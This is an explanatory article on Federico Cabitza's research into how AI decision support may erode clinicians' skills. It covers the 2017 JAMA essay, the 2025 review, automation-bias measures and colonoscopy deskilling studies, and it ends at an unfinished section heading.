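# Federico Cabitza's research on how AI decision support can erode professional skill

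## What Cabitza means by deskilling and why he expects it

Deskilling happens when people lose skills they already had because they practise them less. Federico Cabitza, a computer scientist and professor of human-computer interaction at the University of Milano-Bicocca, has warned since 2017 that this may happen to physicians who work with AI. He is also affiliated with the IRCCS Istituto Ortopedico Galeazzi, an orthopaedic hospital in Milan. Much of his research is on clinicians reading cases with and without decision support, which is software that advises a professional on a case, for example by suggesting a diagnosis, but leaves the decision to the professional.

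Harry Braverman gave the word "deskilling" its classical sense in a 1974 book on the breaking up of skilled work into standardised tasks that need less expertise. Dias Duran, in *Deskilling of medical professionals* (2021), traces the notion in medicine to 1970 and the early days of managed care, and by 1996 Ruth Rinard was describing four decades of new technology in nursing as a story of deskilling. Cabitza applied this worry to machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases instead of following rules someone wrote.

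### The argument of 2017

He did so in *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine* (2017), a two-page opinion essay in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. He wrote it with Raffaele Rasoini and Gian Franco Gensini, two physicians at a study centre in Florence. Of their four worries, they put the reduction of physicians' skills first, ahead of the loss of clinical context, the neglect of uncertainty and the opacity of the models.

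Cabitza's argument is brief. Automated aids save effort, which tempts physicians into over-reliance, meaning that they accept a system's advice more often than its accuracy on the case warrants. Physicians who take the advice do less of the work unaided. With less practice, they become less able to form an opinion from signs, symptoms and data, and perhaps less confident in committing to a diagnosis. This may go unnoticed while the software works, but it causes harm when the system breaks down or gives a wrong answer that a practised physician would have caught.

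The review that Cabitza wrote eight years later with three colleagues, *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025), explains the middle step, the missing practice, more clearly. It describes clinicians moving from hands-on diagnosis to validating the computer's recommendations. In one scenario from the pathology literature, software handles all the simple cases, so pathologists lose touch with the routine lesions that make up most of the work, and the next generation never becomes fluent in reading them.

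In 2017 only the first link had direct evidence. Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini cited two experiments, one on mammograms and one on electrocardiograms, in which some readers did worse when they could see a computer's markings. Such errors are usually called automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice. (Natali and colleagues define it more loosely, as giving a tool undue authority over other sources.) The readers made these errors with the output on the screen, and neither experiment tested whether they had lost any skill once it was gone, which is what deskilling means.

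The essay's only reference for deskilling itself is Timothy Hoff's 2011 study of primary care physicians, who were working with electronic records and clinical guidelines, not machine learning. According to Dias Duran, they described declining clinical knowledge, less trust between physician and patient, a habit of treating different patients alike, and less confidence in their own decisions. These are perceptions, and Hoff partly blamed the way physicians adapted, with completing the record coming to matter more than examining the patient. A month after the essay appeared, *Are physicians worried about computers machine learning their jobs?* (Raamana, 2017) objected that evidence did not support a number of the essay's alarming opinions, which was a fair complaint about the later links of the chain.

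Research from 2008 and 2014, which the essay did not cite, already gave some indirect support for those links. Natali and colleagues invoke "use it or lose it", a principle from research on how the brain changes with experience. Aviation is a closer parallel. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), cockpit automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened the cognitive skills of staying aware of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. If medicine follows the same pattern, clinicians should lose judgement before dexterity. According to the same paper, the field evidence on clinical AI is so far "a contested first signal".

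In 2017 the three authors asked for research on whether over-reliance, even on systems as good as human observers or better, might cause "a subtle loss of self-confidence" and make physicians less willing to give a definitive reading. By 2025 unwillingness to give a definitive assessment was an entry in a table of concerns, with the 2017 essay among its references. A reader of the table could easily take this for a finding, although the essay had raised it only as a question.

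Natali and colleagues note that Cabitza's 2017 essay treats over-reliance as the cause of deskilling, while Robert Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley, writing in 2019 on the promise and perils of AI in medicine, treat it as a possible consequence. Both can be true, because a physician who relies on the software gets worse at the task and then has more reason to rely on it. A small initial dependence would therefore grow without any further change in the technology.

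### Skills lost, never gained, or exchanged

In 2017, Cabitza and his co-authors defined deskilling as a reduction in the level of skill *required to complete a task* once a machine does part of it. This is close to Braverman's sense and describes the job, which can come to require less skill even if the person doing it remains as able as before. The 2025 definition, now in use, describes the person. It defines deskilling as the degradation of competencies that a professional had already acquired, which is what matters when a hospital's system goes down.

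Natali and colleagues distinguish deskilling from two other outcomes, upskilling inhibition and reskilling. In an invented example, a hospital buys software that marks suspected nodules on chest scans. A senior radiologist who was good at finding nodules before the purchase has been deskilled if, after some years of reading marked scans, she misses nodules she would once have found when the software is down. A trainee who arrived after the purchase misses the same nodules, but he has lost no skill because he never learned to search an unmarked scan. His case is upskilling inhibition, the loss of chances to acquire a skill in the first place; other authors call a similar outcome "never-skilling". A third clinician now spends most of her time checking the software's output. She has become slower on unmarked scans but very good at telling when the software has marked a blood vessel as a nodule.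 This is reskilling, in which new skills replace old ones.

The radiologist and the trainee would get the same score on a test with unmarked scans. Only an earlier score could distinguish the radiologist, who needs to practice the skill again, from the trainee, who needs to be taught it. The third clinician would simply look worse on the same test unless someone also tested how well she catches the software's mistakes. Natali and colleagues criticize the literature for failing to distinguish skill erosion from upskilling inhibition.

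The need for an earlier score also explains a disagreement about how easy deskilling is to see. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the atrophy of a skill through repeated automation bias. Each act of delegation may be reasonable on its own, but together they erode the skill. The paper treats this as the most visible way AI can harm a learner's skill, because assessments that used to show competence no longer do. Natali and colleagues, however, call the process gradual and often imperceptible. Deskilling is easier to see in a training programme, where examiners test people regularly. It seems harder to notice in senior physicians, few of whom sit regular tests without their usual tools. Dias Duran adds that a good measure would also have to isolate the technology's effect on a skill from everything else that affects it.

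### Kinds of deskilling

Natali and colleagues distinguish five kinds of deskilling by the skill that is lost. Among these, technical deskilling is a decline in the ability to carry out particular tasks, such as a manual procedure or an examination. Decision-making deskilling is a decline in critical thinking and diagnostic ability among clinicians who rely on algorithms to make decisions. Social deskilling is the erosion of interpersonal skill as systems take over some of the contact with patients.

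The idea of moral deskilling comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Following Aristotle, she argues that people acquire moral skill by making moral judgements in concrete situations and giving reasons for them, and that the skill fades if they stop using it. In a clinic, moral skill includes breaking bad news with compassion and noticing when a recommended treatment conflicts with what the patient values. A physician who lets software settle the value-laden part of a decision gets less practice at this.

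The boundaries between these kinds of deskilling are loose. Dias Duran uses only two kinds, technical and moral, and her technical kind includes the diagnostic judgement that falls under decision-making in the 2025 list. The fifth kind, semiotic deskilling, is Cabitza's own and overlaps with the others.

### Signs and what the record leaves out

Semiotics is the study of signs, and Cabitza uses the term semiotic deskilling for a decline in physicians' ability to interpret them. Such signs include a change in breathing, a hesitation in answering a question, or the look of a patient who is sicker than the chart suggests. He introduced the term in a 2021 book chapter, *Cobra AI*, and tied it to medical over-use, meaning tests and treatments that patients do not need, presumably because a physician who cannot settle a question at the bedside will order another test. In a 2017 paper he used a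 related term, semiotic desensitisation, for the stage at which physicians respond less and less to the varied signs a patient presents and more and more to the data in records, registries and decision support systems. Desensitisation leads to deskilling because physicians who stop attending to signs will in time become worse at reading them.

The idea already appears in the JAMA essay, in the section on "the demise of context". Machine learning works on what someone has recorded. If physicians come to treat the record as a complete picture of the patient, they may forget that anything exists outside it, and lose both their interest in judging the patient as a whole and their ability to do so.

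The essay's example is a model for predicting death from pneumonia. Researchers built it to help decide whom to admit to hospital and whom to treat as an outpatient. In data on 14,199 patients, 5.4% of those with asthma died, compared with 11.3% of those without it. But the hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and that care kept them alive. The model had no information about this practice, so it treated asthma as protective. Anyone who followed its predictions would have sent home some of the patients at greatest risk.

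The result surprised the researchers, whose medical knowledge ruled out that asthma could protect anyone from pneumonia. They could trace the error because one of their models had rules that a person could read. In a more opaque model, the same error might have stayed hidden. Semiotic deskilling could make such errors harder to notice, because a physician who no longer knows what a dangerous pneumonia looks like, apart from the score, has nothing to check the score against.

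### Epistemic sclerosis

Cabitza's other 2021 coinage, epistemic sclerosis, concerns medical knowledge rather than the physician. It means that this knowledge hardens when AI learns from past interpretations and keeps feeding them back into practice.

Developers train a diagnostic model on cases labelled with a "right" answer, which comes from the judgement of observers who often disagree. The 2017 essay attributes this disagreement only partly to the observers, because many medical phenomena are themselves ambiguous. In one study it cites, disagreement over how to identify and count stained tumour cells in blood undermined the models meant to classify them. Developers usually leave this ambiguity out of the model, so the physician receives a category with no sign of the doubt behind it. Physicians who accept the category enter it in the record. If developers train later models on those records,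 those models learn in part from the advice of earlier ones, and what was one interpretation among several starts to look like fact.

Natali and colleagues expect the damage to be greatest in complex, ambiguous or thinly documented cases, where progress depends on someone reinterpreting what is already known. A disease that was undescribed when the training cases were gathered has no label, so a model that cannot abstain will give the first patients who have it a familiar label. Clinicians must notice that this label does not fit before they can correct it, so semiotic deskilling and epistemic sclerosis would reinforce each other. Katherine Drabiak and colleagues, cited in the review, argue that a deskilled profession also makes better systems harder to train.

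These ideas are theoretical. For both of Cabitza's terms, the review cites his own chapter but no measurements, and it is not obvious how anyone would measure sclerosis. The pneumonia case shows that a model can entrench a misleading pattern, but not that a profession loses the ability to recognize one.

Cabitza expects deskilling to end in what the psychologist Gary Klein calls the "second singularity". In the first singularity, machines outgrow human intelligence. In the second, people hand over decisions so often and for so long that they lose the know-how and nobody can recover it. In an interview, Mediatrends' *Don't be afraid of super intelligence* (2025), Cabitza called this the real threat, ahead of superintelligence. He added that people may lose their skills and, more importantly, "our will to pass them on". A skill that one generation neglects can come back only if somebody still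 teaches it.

### Two objections

Medicine has lost skills before without being worse off. Optimists compare AI to the stethoscope or to imaging, which extended what physicians could do. Dias Duran acknowledges that before X-rays and CT scans, physicians were skilled at recognizing pneumonia from small changes in breathing, and that although scans displaced much of that ability, errors decreased and patients received better care. But she argues that AI differs from earlier tools because almost anyone can develop it and because it promises to automate work at better than human accuracy. Only the second difference has much to do with skill, and the JAMA essay has a more precise version of it: decision support based on machine learning binds data to a "categorical interpretation". A physician still has to interpret the sound from a stethoscope, whereas a diagnostic system supplies the interpretation.

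Cabitza and his co-authors accept part of the objection. In their 2025 review, they acknowledge that some competencies will evolve instead of disappearing, and that supervising the software and critically appraising its output will become more important. But supervision draws on the old skill. In one interview study cited in the review, on tools for diagnosing rare diseases, people worried that clinicians who rely less on their own judgement would become less able to validate the algorithm's output or spot its biases. The clinician in the example above, who can tell a vessel from a nodule, learned the difference by reading scans. Whether someone could learn it from checking software alone is an open question, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

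The other objection accepts that physicians will lose skill but denies that this matters. As AI grows more reliable, a physician's own skill would make a difference less often, and at some point the burden of maintaining it outweighs the benefit. Sparrow and Hatherley discuss this possibility, but their point about fragility counts against it, because a profession may forget how to do a task altogether and then depend entirely on the machine. Breakdowns are the lesser worry, since a hospital can keep a second system ready, much as it keeps a generator. Errors are harder to guard against, because a second system that learned from the same records may well make the same mistake. The value of a human check then depends on how often the clinician is right when clinician and software disagree, and both better software and deskilling reduce how often that happens.

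Sparrow and Hatherley also ask whether the skill has value in itself, apart from its benefit to patients. Vallor's account suggests a reason to think that moral skill, at least, does, since on her view a person must have it to be good and cannot have it without exercising it. That case is harder to make for finding nodules. If a machine always did that better, a radiologist might miss the work, but it is hard to see what the patient would lose.

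## The 2025 review and its research agenda

Cabitza conceived and supervised the 2025 review, and his three co-authors carried it out. Chiara Natali and Luca Marconi, both of the University of Milano-Bicocca, contributed equally as first authors. Natali led the conceptual work, and Marconi led the methodology. Leslye Denisse Dias Duran, of the Institute of Philosophy at Ruhr University Bochum, did the literature review and wrote the discussion of ethics with Natali. The paper appeared in *Artificial Intelligence Review* in August 2025. It combines a systematic review, which follows fixed search rules, with a less structured narrative review.

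### How the authors found their papers

For the systematic part, Natali and colleagues searched PubMed, Scopus and Web of Science for papers that combined a term for skill loss with one for medicine and one for AI or decision support. The search returned 60 records, of which 31 were duplicates. They excluded seven of the remaining 29 based on the title and abstract and six more after reading the full text, which left 16. They found six more papers by following citations from those 16, for a total of 22.

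The review included only papers that dealt "directly and significantly" with deskilling. This rule keeps out passing mentions, but it also favours writers who already thought deskilling worth an article. Two of the 22 papers, Cabitza's 2017 essay and Dias Duran's 2021 article, are by the reviewers themselves. The introduction gives "skill decay" and "skill fade" as other names for deskilling, but the search terms included neither, nor any phrase for failing to learn a skill in the first place. The systematic part's account of upskilling inhibition therefore comes from papers that turned up because they discuss skill loss.

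The narrative part draws on 62 papers, which the authors found mainly through Google Scholar and by following citations forwards and backwards, and chose for conceptual relevance and variety of viewpoint. Some of the 22 are among them, so the two parts together cover fewer than 84 papers. Another team could hardly reproduce this selection, but it includes people who were mostly absent from the database results. In a 2020 survey, trainee doctors in London worried that AI would slow the development of their clinical judgement and practical skills, though they expected it to help their training in research and audit. Most patients in a study of skin cancer screening welcomed AI but still counted the deskilling of their doctors among its risks. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan describe a kind of deskilling that starts before any clinician uses the software, when developers treat local experts as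 mere data collectors and ignore their other knowledge.

### Seventeen concerns

The authors drew 17 concerns about deskilling from the 22 papers. They sorted these by the skills that trainee physicians in Britain must demonstrate in an examination called PACES, the Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills. PACES covers seven skills, and the authors merged two overlapping pairs to get five groups. Twelve concerns fitted these groups. The other five did not, because PACES tests individual doctors and does not cover what happens to a team or how a doctor works with software. The authors added two groups for them, one organisational and one specific to AI.

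| Group | Concerns, with the number of papers listed for each |
|---|---|
| Physical examination and signs | Weaker examination skills (6); weaker manual skills (5); less skill development (3) |
| Communication and patients' concerns | Worse communication (4); worse relationship with patients (5) |
| Differential diagnosis | Lower diagnostic accuracy (4); loss of clinical knowledge and interpretation (8) |
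| Clinical judgement | Poorer reasoning (8); unwillingness to give a definitive assessment (4); poorer decisions (5) |
| Patient welfare | Weaker moral skills (4); less patient safety (2) |
| Organisational (added) | Damage to the integrity of the system (4); weaker teamwork and awareness of the situation (2) |
| AI-specific (added) | Errors from human–computer interaction (2); dependence and less motivation to learn (5); inability to understand or challenge the output (6) |

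Several concerns are about clinicians losing practice. For example, pathologists may lose touch with common lesions once software handles the simple cases. A participant in an interview study by Aquino and colleagues said that clinicians become expert through the number and difficulty of the cases they handle, not through years of service alone. If that is right, the software erodes skill by lightening the caseload, which is also one of its main attractions.

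In ophthalmology, Levy and colleagues write that combining deep learning with optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the layers of the retina, improves diagnosis. But they fear that trainees will decide from the scan alone, without examining the patient thoroughly. In anaesthesiology, Ruskin and colleagues describe clinicians who might prescribe a drug only when an alert suggests it. The harm then comes from a missing alert, which is harder to notice than a wrong suggestion.

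### What a count of concerns can show

Six of the 22 papers report what people think about AI in medicine. Natali and colleagues class all six as interview studies, although one, on radiographers, was a global survey. Another ten are review articles built on conceptual analysis, and the rest are three reviews of other kinds, one essay and two opinion pieces. None tested clinicians' unaided skill before and after they worked with AI.

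A count of concerns in such papers measures how widely writers share a worry. It helps to show where to look, and it is some evidence that the worry is not peculiar to one specialty, since the papers range from neurosurgery to psychiatry. It cannot show how often deskilling happens, or which skill goes first. Nor are the counts independent of one another. A single essay, by Rafner and colleagues, is listed under nine of the 17 concerns, and its subject is workers in many fields. Levy's article, listed under seven, is two pages long. Eight papers on poorer clinical reasoning against two on patient safety does not mean that reasoning is four times as likely to suffer. (The running text, unlike the table of concerns, names three papers on patient safety.)

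Nine of the papers define deskilling, all as a reduction in existing skills. The others don't make clear whether they mean loss of skill, failure to learn or a change in the job. The review criticizes this confusion but repeats it, because its list of concerns about deskilling includes "less skill development", which describes upskilling inhibition.

The narrative part has a similar weakness. It comes closest to measurement when it cites a 2003 experiment on electrocardiogram reading, but that experiment shows automation bias, not a loss of skill.

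The authors acknowledge that PACES tests doctors in controlled conditions and may miss much of what clinical competence involves on a ward. They used it as one of the closest measurable proxies available. AI also changes faster than reviews can be completed, and only one of the 22 papers, by Choudhury and Chaudhry, names large language models in its title. The authors also warn of publication bias, journals' preference for positive results, which they expect to make medical AI look better than it is. Their own sample may be biased the other way, because the search would have found a study in which clinicians kept or improved their skills only if it used one of the phrases for losing them.

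### Does over-reliance come first?

Natali and colleagues report a disagreement over whether over-reliance causes deskilling or results from it, but they don't try to settle it. They attribute the second view to Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), whose paper, *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, in fact describes influence in both directions. *Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine*, a separate review, treats over-reliance as a cause of deskilling but expects over-reliance especially among younger and less experienced physicians. This suggests that a lack of skill can also come before over-reliance, at least in people who are still learning.

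The most detailed account of how the two might interact comes from a study of a firm that had automated part of its accounting. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) presents the findings as a causal loop model, which traces how changes in one factor alter the others. In the model, as people rely more on automation, they and their organisation grow complacent. Workers become less aware of what they are doing, do less to maintain their competence and check the output less carefully, and their skills erode. Both they and their managers may fail to notice. Natali and colleagues cite the study only for the term "skill erosion", though its model is directly relevant to the question they leave open.

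If over-reliance and skill loss reinforce each other, it still matters to a hospital which comes first. If experienced physicians begin to over-rely while their skills are intact, the hospital should look first at how the software presents its advice. If they begin only after their skills have slipped, they need practice, and a better presentation would help them little. A study could distinguish these cases by measuring reliance and unaided skill several times in the same physicians to see which changes first.

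### Law, aviation and finance

Natali and colleagues extend the argument to other professions in which mistakes have serious consequences and experts increasingly rely on AI. Their systematic search covered only medicine, so these parallels are illustrations of varying strength. For aviation, they cite incidents attributed partly to pilots' weaker manual flying, but for law and finance they mostly describe what might happen.

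Their example from law is apprenticeship, in which junior lawyers traditionally learn by reviewing and drafting documents under senior lawyers' supervision. If software takes over much of that work, the juniors lose the practice, and if the seniors also come to rely on it, they have less to teach. Hospitals face the same problem when a senior physician who has relied on AI for years can no longer teach a difficult technique. Upskilling inhibition in one generation and deskilling in the one above it would then reinforce each other, and a firm might not notice until the last people trained in the old way retire.

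Deskilling also complicates responsibility. Current legal and ethical rules expect a human professional to answer for a decision, and patients rely on a clinician's duty of care, but a deskilled clinician might reply that the algorithm was misleading. The authors borrow Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. They see similar pressure on a judge whose software recommends a sentence, or a credit officer given a risk score for a mortgage application. Deskilling makes this arrangement less fair and less useful, because the person with the authority to overrule the system can no longer tell when to do so.

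The 2025 review's remaining concern is that whole organisations could lose a skill. One deskilled radiologist is manageable, since a colleague can take over. But a hospital usually introduces software for a whole department at once, so colleagues would lose the same skill over the same years, and nobody could step in when the system went down. Panesar and colleagues, writing on neurosurgery, expect deskilled staff to make more errors and need more supervision at such moments, when the people who might supervise them are busiest. The accounting firm is a real example. When it stopped using its software, its accountants struggled to do the work by hand and clients suffered disruption, according to UQ SchoolsNet's *AI and skillsets* (2024).

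### The research half of the agenda

The review ends with an agenda in nine areas. Five mostly concern remedies, such as software design, training and policy. The other four concern research and address the gaps in the 22 papers fairly directly.

Natali and colleagues first want researchers to say whether they are studying deskilling, upskilling inhibition or reskilling. They then ask for long-term studies alongside live monitoring of AI use in wards, courtrooms and cockpits. Monitoring might pick up early signs, such as clinicians responding more slowly or exercising less independent judgement. Long-term studies would show whether early over-reliance settles down or gets worse, and whether a junior lawyer who uses an AI research assistant develops the same analytical skills as one who trained without it. The agenda cites only two sources for this kind of work, which shows how little of it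 existed. One is the 2003 electrocardiogram experiment, and the other is an article on AI for glaucoma that reports a concern about deskilling.

Live monitoring records people only while they work with the software, a limit the review does not discuss. If a radiologist agrees with the software more often each year, she may be deferring to it, or the software may have improved, and the logs alone are not enough to determine which. Measuring what she can still do on her own requires testing her without the software.

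The agenda also calls for interviews alongside performance data, because a score cannot show whether a physician trusts the tool or feels less like a physician. It recommends that researchers publish failures, including cases in which AI contributed to a misdiagnosis or a loss of skill. Journals could help by requiring an assessment of risks as well as benefits. The agenda recommends that evaluations cover skill retention, mental engagement and professional autonomy in addition to accuracy, but it does not specify how to measure the first three.

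### A study that would meet it

Suppose twenty hospitals plan to buy software that marks suspected nodules on chest scans. Researchers draw lots to decide when each hospital gets it, with start dates spread over three years. Before the first installation, every radiologist and trainee reads a set of unmarked scans for which the researchers know the right answers. They read a fresh set of equal difficulty every six months. Scores from hospitals still waiting for the software show how performance changes for other reasons, such as a heavier workload or better scanners.

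At each session the participants also read marked scans, some of which are deliberately mismarked. Senior radiologists have been deskilled if their unaided scores fall compared with those of their peers at the waiting hospitals. Trainees show upskilling inhibition if their scores rise more slowly than those of trainees at the same stage elsewhere. If unaided scores fall while people get better at catching the software's mistakes, there has been some reskilling, and the hospital must decide whether the gain makes up for the loss.

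Between sessions, logs record how often each reader changes a judgement to match the software, and each year the researchers interview the readers about why they do so. Comparing the logs with the test scores would show whether reliance tends to rise before or after skill falls. The researchers register the design in advance and commit to publishing whatever they find.

Such a study would be hard to run. Senior physicians may refuse to sit tests, and few hospitals will wait three years for software they want now. Once every hospital has the software, there is no comparison group left, and this may happen before a slow decline becomes visible. The tests are also practice, and reading unmarked scans twice a year might preserve some of the skill whose loss the study is meant to measure. Researchers could check for this by testing some participants only at the beginning and the end.

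## What has been measured with AI present and after it is removed

A radiologist who gives a wrong answer after seeing wrong AI advice may not have lost any skill, and only a test without the AI can show whether she has. Most experiments on clinicians and AI, including Cabitza's own, lack such a test, and the few studies that have one have had different results.

### Errors made with the advice on screen

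Cabitza cited two experiments in *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine* (2017). In the first, from 2013, 50 people read mammograms on which software had marked suspicious areas. According to the paper, the readers who were better at telling cancer from normal tissue had a 14% fall in sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, on difficult images. In the second, from 2003, 30 internal medicine residents read electrocardiograms, and their accuracy fell from 57% to 48% when the recordings carried a wrong computer diagnosis.

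These results are good evidence of automation bias, but the mammogram result shows why such errors are a poor sign of lost skill. The readers who did worse were the more able ones, and nothing suggests their skill had declined before the experiment. The markings seem to have interfered with a skill they still had.

### Who gives way to whom

Many studies of reliance count how often a clinician's final decision matches the software's advice. This count is misleading because it includes clinicians who had already reached the same answer alone. Cabitza's group presented more informative measures at a 2023 conference on human–computer interaction. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, with Cabitza as senior author, developed these measures further in *Under what influence* (2026) and applied them to four experiments. All four used a human-first protocol, in which the clinician records a judgement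 before seeing the advice.

The researchers give every decision a code of three digits, for the clinician's first judgement, the software's advice and the clinician's final judgement. Each digit is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Four of the eight possible codes describe cases in which the clinician and the software disagreed at first:

| Code | What happened |
|---|---|
| 100 | The clinician was right but gave way to wrong advice |
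| 101 | The clinician was right and resisted wrong advice |
| 010 | The clinician was wrong and rejected correct advice |
| 011 | The clinician was wrong and accepted correct advice |

To measure automation bias, Campagner and colleagues compare the odds of giving way to wrong advice with the odds of resisting it. If N is the total number of decisions and n100 and n101 are the numbers with those codes, then:

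automation bias = [n100 / (N − n100)] ÷ [n101 / (N − n101)]

Suppose a group of clinicians makes 200 decisions, of which 20 are coded 100 and 10 are coded 101. Automation bias is then (20/180) ÷ (10/190), or about 2.1. A value above 1 means that clinicians abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice more often than they kept it, and a value below 1 means the opposite.

A simpler calculation would use only the 30 cases in which the clinicians were initially right and the software was wrong. The clinicians followed the software in 20 of these, or 67%. Campagner and colleagues prefer the odds ratio, partly because it uses all 200 decisions and so may give more precise estimates. But the other 170 decisions don't show how these clinicians respond to wrong advice when they are initially right, and the percentage is easier to understand.

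The same formula with codes 010 and 011 measures conservatism bias, the tendency to keep a wrong judgement although the advice is correct. (The 2026 paper calls this "self-anchoring bias".)

### The results of 2026

The paper reports a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, but its counts for the four experiments add up to only 314 clinicians. In most of the experiments, the researchers simulated an AI system with a fixed accuracy.

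| Task | Clinicians | Accuracy of the advice | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| Electrocardiograms | 21 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 7 | 78% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| All four | | | 0.19 | 2.00 |

The combined figures mostly reflect the endoscopy experiment, which supplied about 12,000 of the decisions. The X-ray experiment had only seven orthopaedists, who read 12 images each. The MRI figure of 0.02 is also doubtful, because the paper's breakdown by type of user has no value below 0.03.

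Even so, over-reliance does not fully explain the pattern. An automation bias of 0.19 means that clinicians who were initially right followed wrong advice roughly one time in six. When they were initially wrong, they were about twice as likely to reject correct advice as to accept it. Clinicians changed their judgement in only 8% of decisions, and in all four experiments these changes were more often for the better than for the worse.

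The radiologists reading knee scans were the most stubborn, and Campagner and colleagues suggest an information campaign to teach them what the technology can do. But these radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own, and the simulated system was right 80%. They had little reason to defer to it in general, even if doing so would have helped them in particular cases.

These results weaken the first step in Cabitza's argument, that physicians come to rely too much on software because it is convenient. They don't refute it, since a clinician who is wary of an unfamiliar system in an experiment may become less wary after two years of daily use.

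The measures also do not show whether skill changes over time, because the experiments did not test the same clinicians before they began using AI and again after long use. The automation bias measure counts only cases in which the first judgement was right. If a deskilled radiologist misses a fracture on her own and the software misses it too, her decision is coded 000 and does not count as automation bias. She could therefore lose much of her skill without any rise in her measured automation bias.

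The first judgements could be more useful, because if a hospital recorded them for years, a fall in the share that were right might reveal deskilling. But a clinician who knows that advice is coming may put less effort into her first answer. A 2020 experiment on mammograms by Du-Crow and colleagues found that readers detected less when they expected AI support. A real test of unaided skill therefore has to take place when clinicians don't expect advice.

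### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known study of this kind was done at four endoscopy centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a physician looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the physician finds at least one adenoma, and physicians with higher rates prevent more cancers. In late 2021, the centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen during the procedure.

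Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

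The study appeared in August 2025, the same month as the review by Natali and colleagues, whose literature search was already complete. It was observational, although some later accounts are unclear about this. *Brainrot* (2026), for example, describes the colonoscopies as randomly assigned in order to compare quality before and after exposure. Once the centres had the software, they did use it on randomly selected days. But every endoscopist was exposed to it, and the study compared patients seen at different times.

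### What else could explain the fall

The later group of patients was younger, with a median age of 59 against 62 in the earlier group, and younger people have fewer adenomas. It also included more men and more sedated patients, and Budzyń and colleagues point out that these differences would normally raise detection. After they adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than in the earlier group. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred, so they could adjust only partly for differences in risk.

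Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to take patients from waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the result. They also had no data on withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the instrument out. If the endoscopists hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas without having lost skill.

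Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with the software on. This is also below the 28.4% rate from before they had any software, though the difference was not statistically significant. Deskilling could explain the lower rate if the software made up for only part of the lost skill. A change in the patients could explain it just as well, since it would lower detection with or without the software.

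Another objection is that two secondary outcomes, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls this "difficult to square with genuine skill loss". The objection is only half convincing, because the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop was about the same proportion as the drop in the detection rate, and it narrowly missed significance. Detection of advanced adenomas did not fall at all (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so there is no sign that the endoscopists missed more of the growths that matter most.

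The speed of the change is also a reason to doubt that the endoscopists lost skill to the software. Budzyń and colleagues themselves argue that such experienced physicians would not change much in a few months, which is why they consider an unrelated drift in skill unlikely. A change in attention seems more plausible. An endoscopist who is used to waiting for a marker may search less actively on a day when none will appear. That would still harm patients, but it might disappear after a few weeks without the software. The study did not test whether it does.

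In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that endoscopists had shifted their skill and effort from spotting growths to exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what they found. This is possible, but the study did not measure an improvement in any skill. Another letter raised the objection that the detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are harder to see. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that including them might make the effect larger. They described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to find out "whether this effect is genuine".

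### Three years at a Japanese centre

A longer study found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had installed detection software in half its examination rooms, so the same physicians worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that there were 53 endoscopists.

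Okumura and colleagues grouped endoscopists by whether they had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software was introduced. They then tracked a running total of each group's results. When working without the software, the group with the higher initial detection rate continued to improve, while the other group showed no significant change.

If lack of practice erodes skill, three years should erode it more than three months, so this result is evidence against a rapid and general decline. But every endoscopist had access to the software, so nobody knows how much they would have improved without it. The weaker group's flat results could even reflect some upskilling inhibition. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study "the first robust evidence" that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists, but acknowledges that it covered a single centre and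 that the research team included developers of the software.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, reports that endoscopists found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without the software, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than double. It suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. That would be an effect of AI while it is present, not a loss of skill. The two groups of patients may also have been less well matched than they appear, which would weaken the study's reassuring result too.

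Neither study included beginners, who have the most to learn. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a prospective trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, whose participants had different levels of experience. Mori also co-authored the Polish study.

### What clinicians notice in themselves

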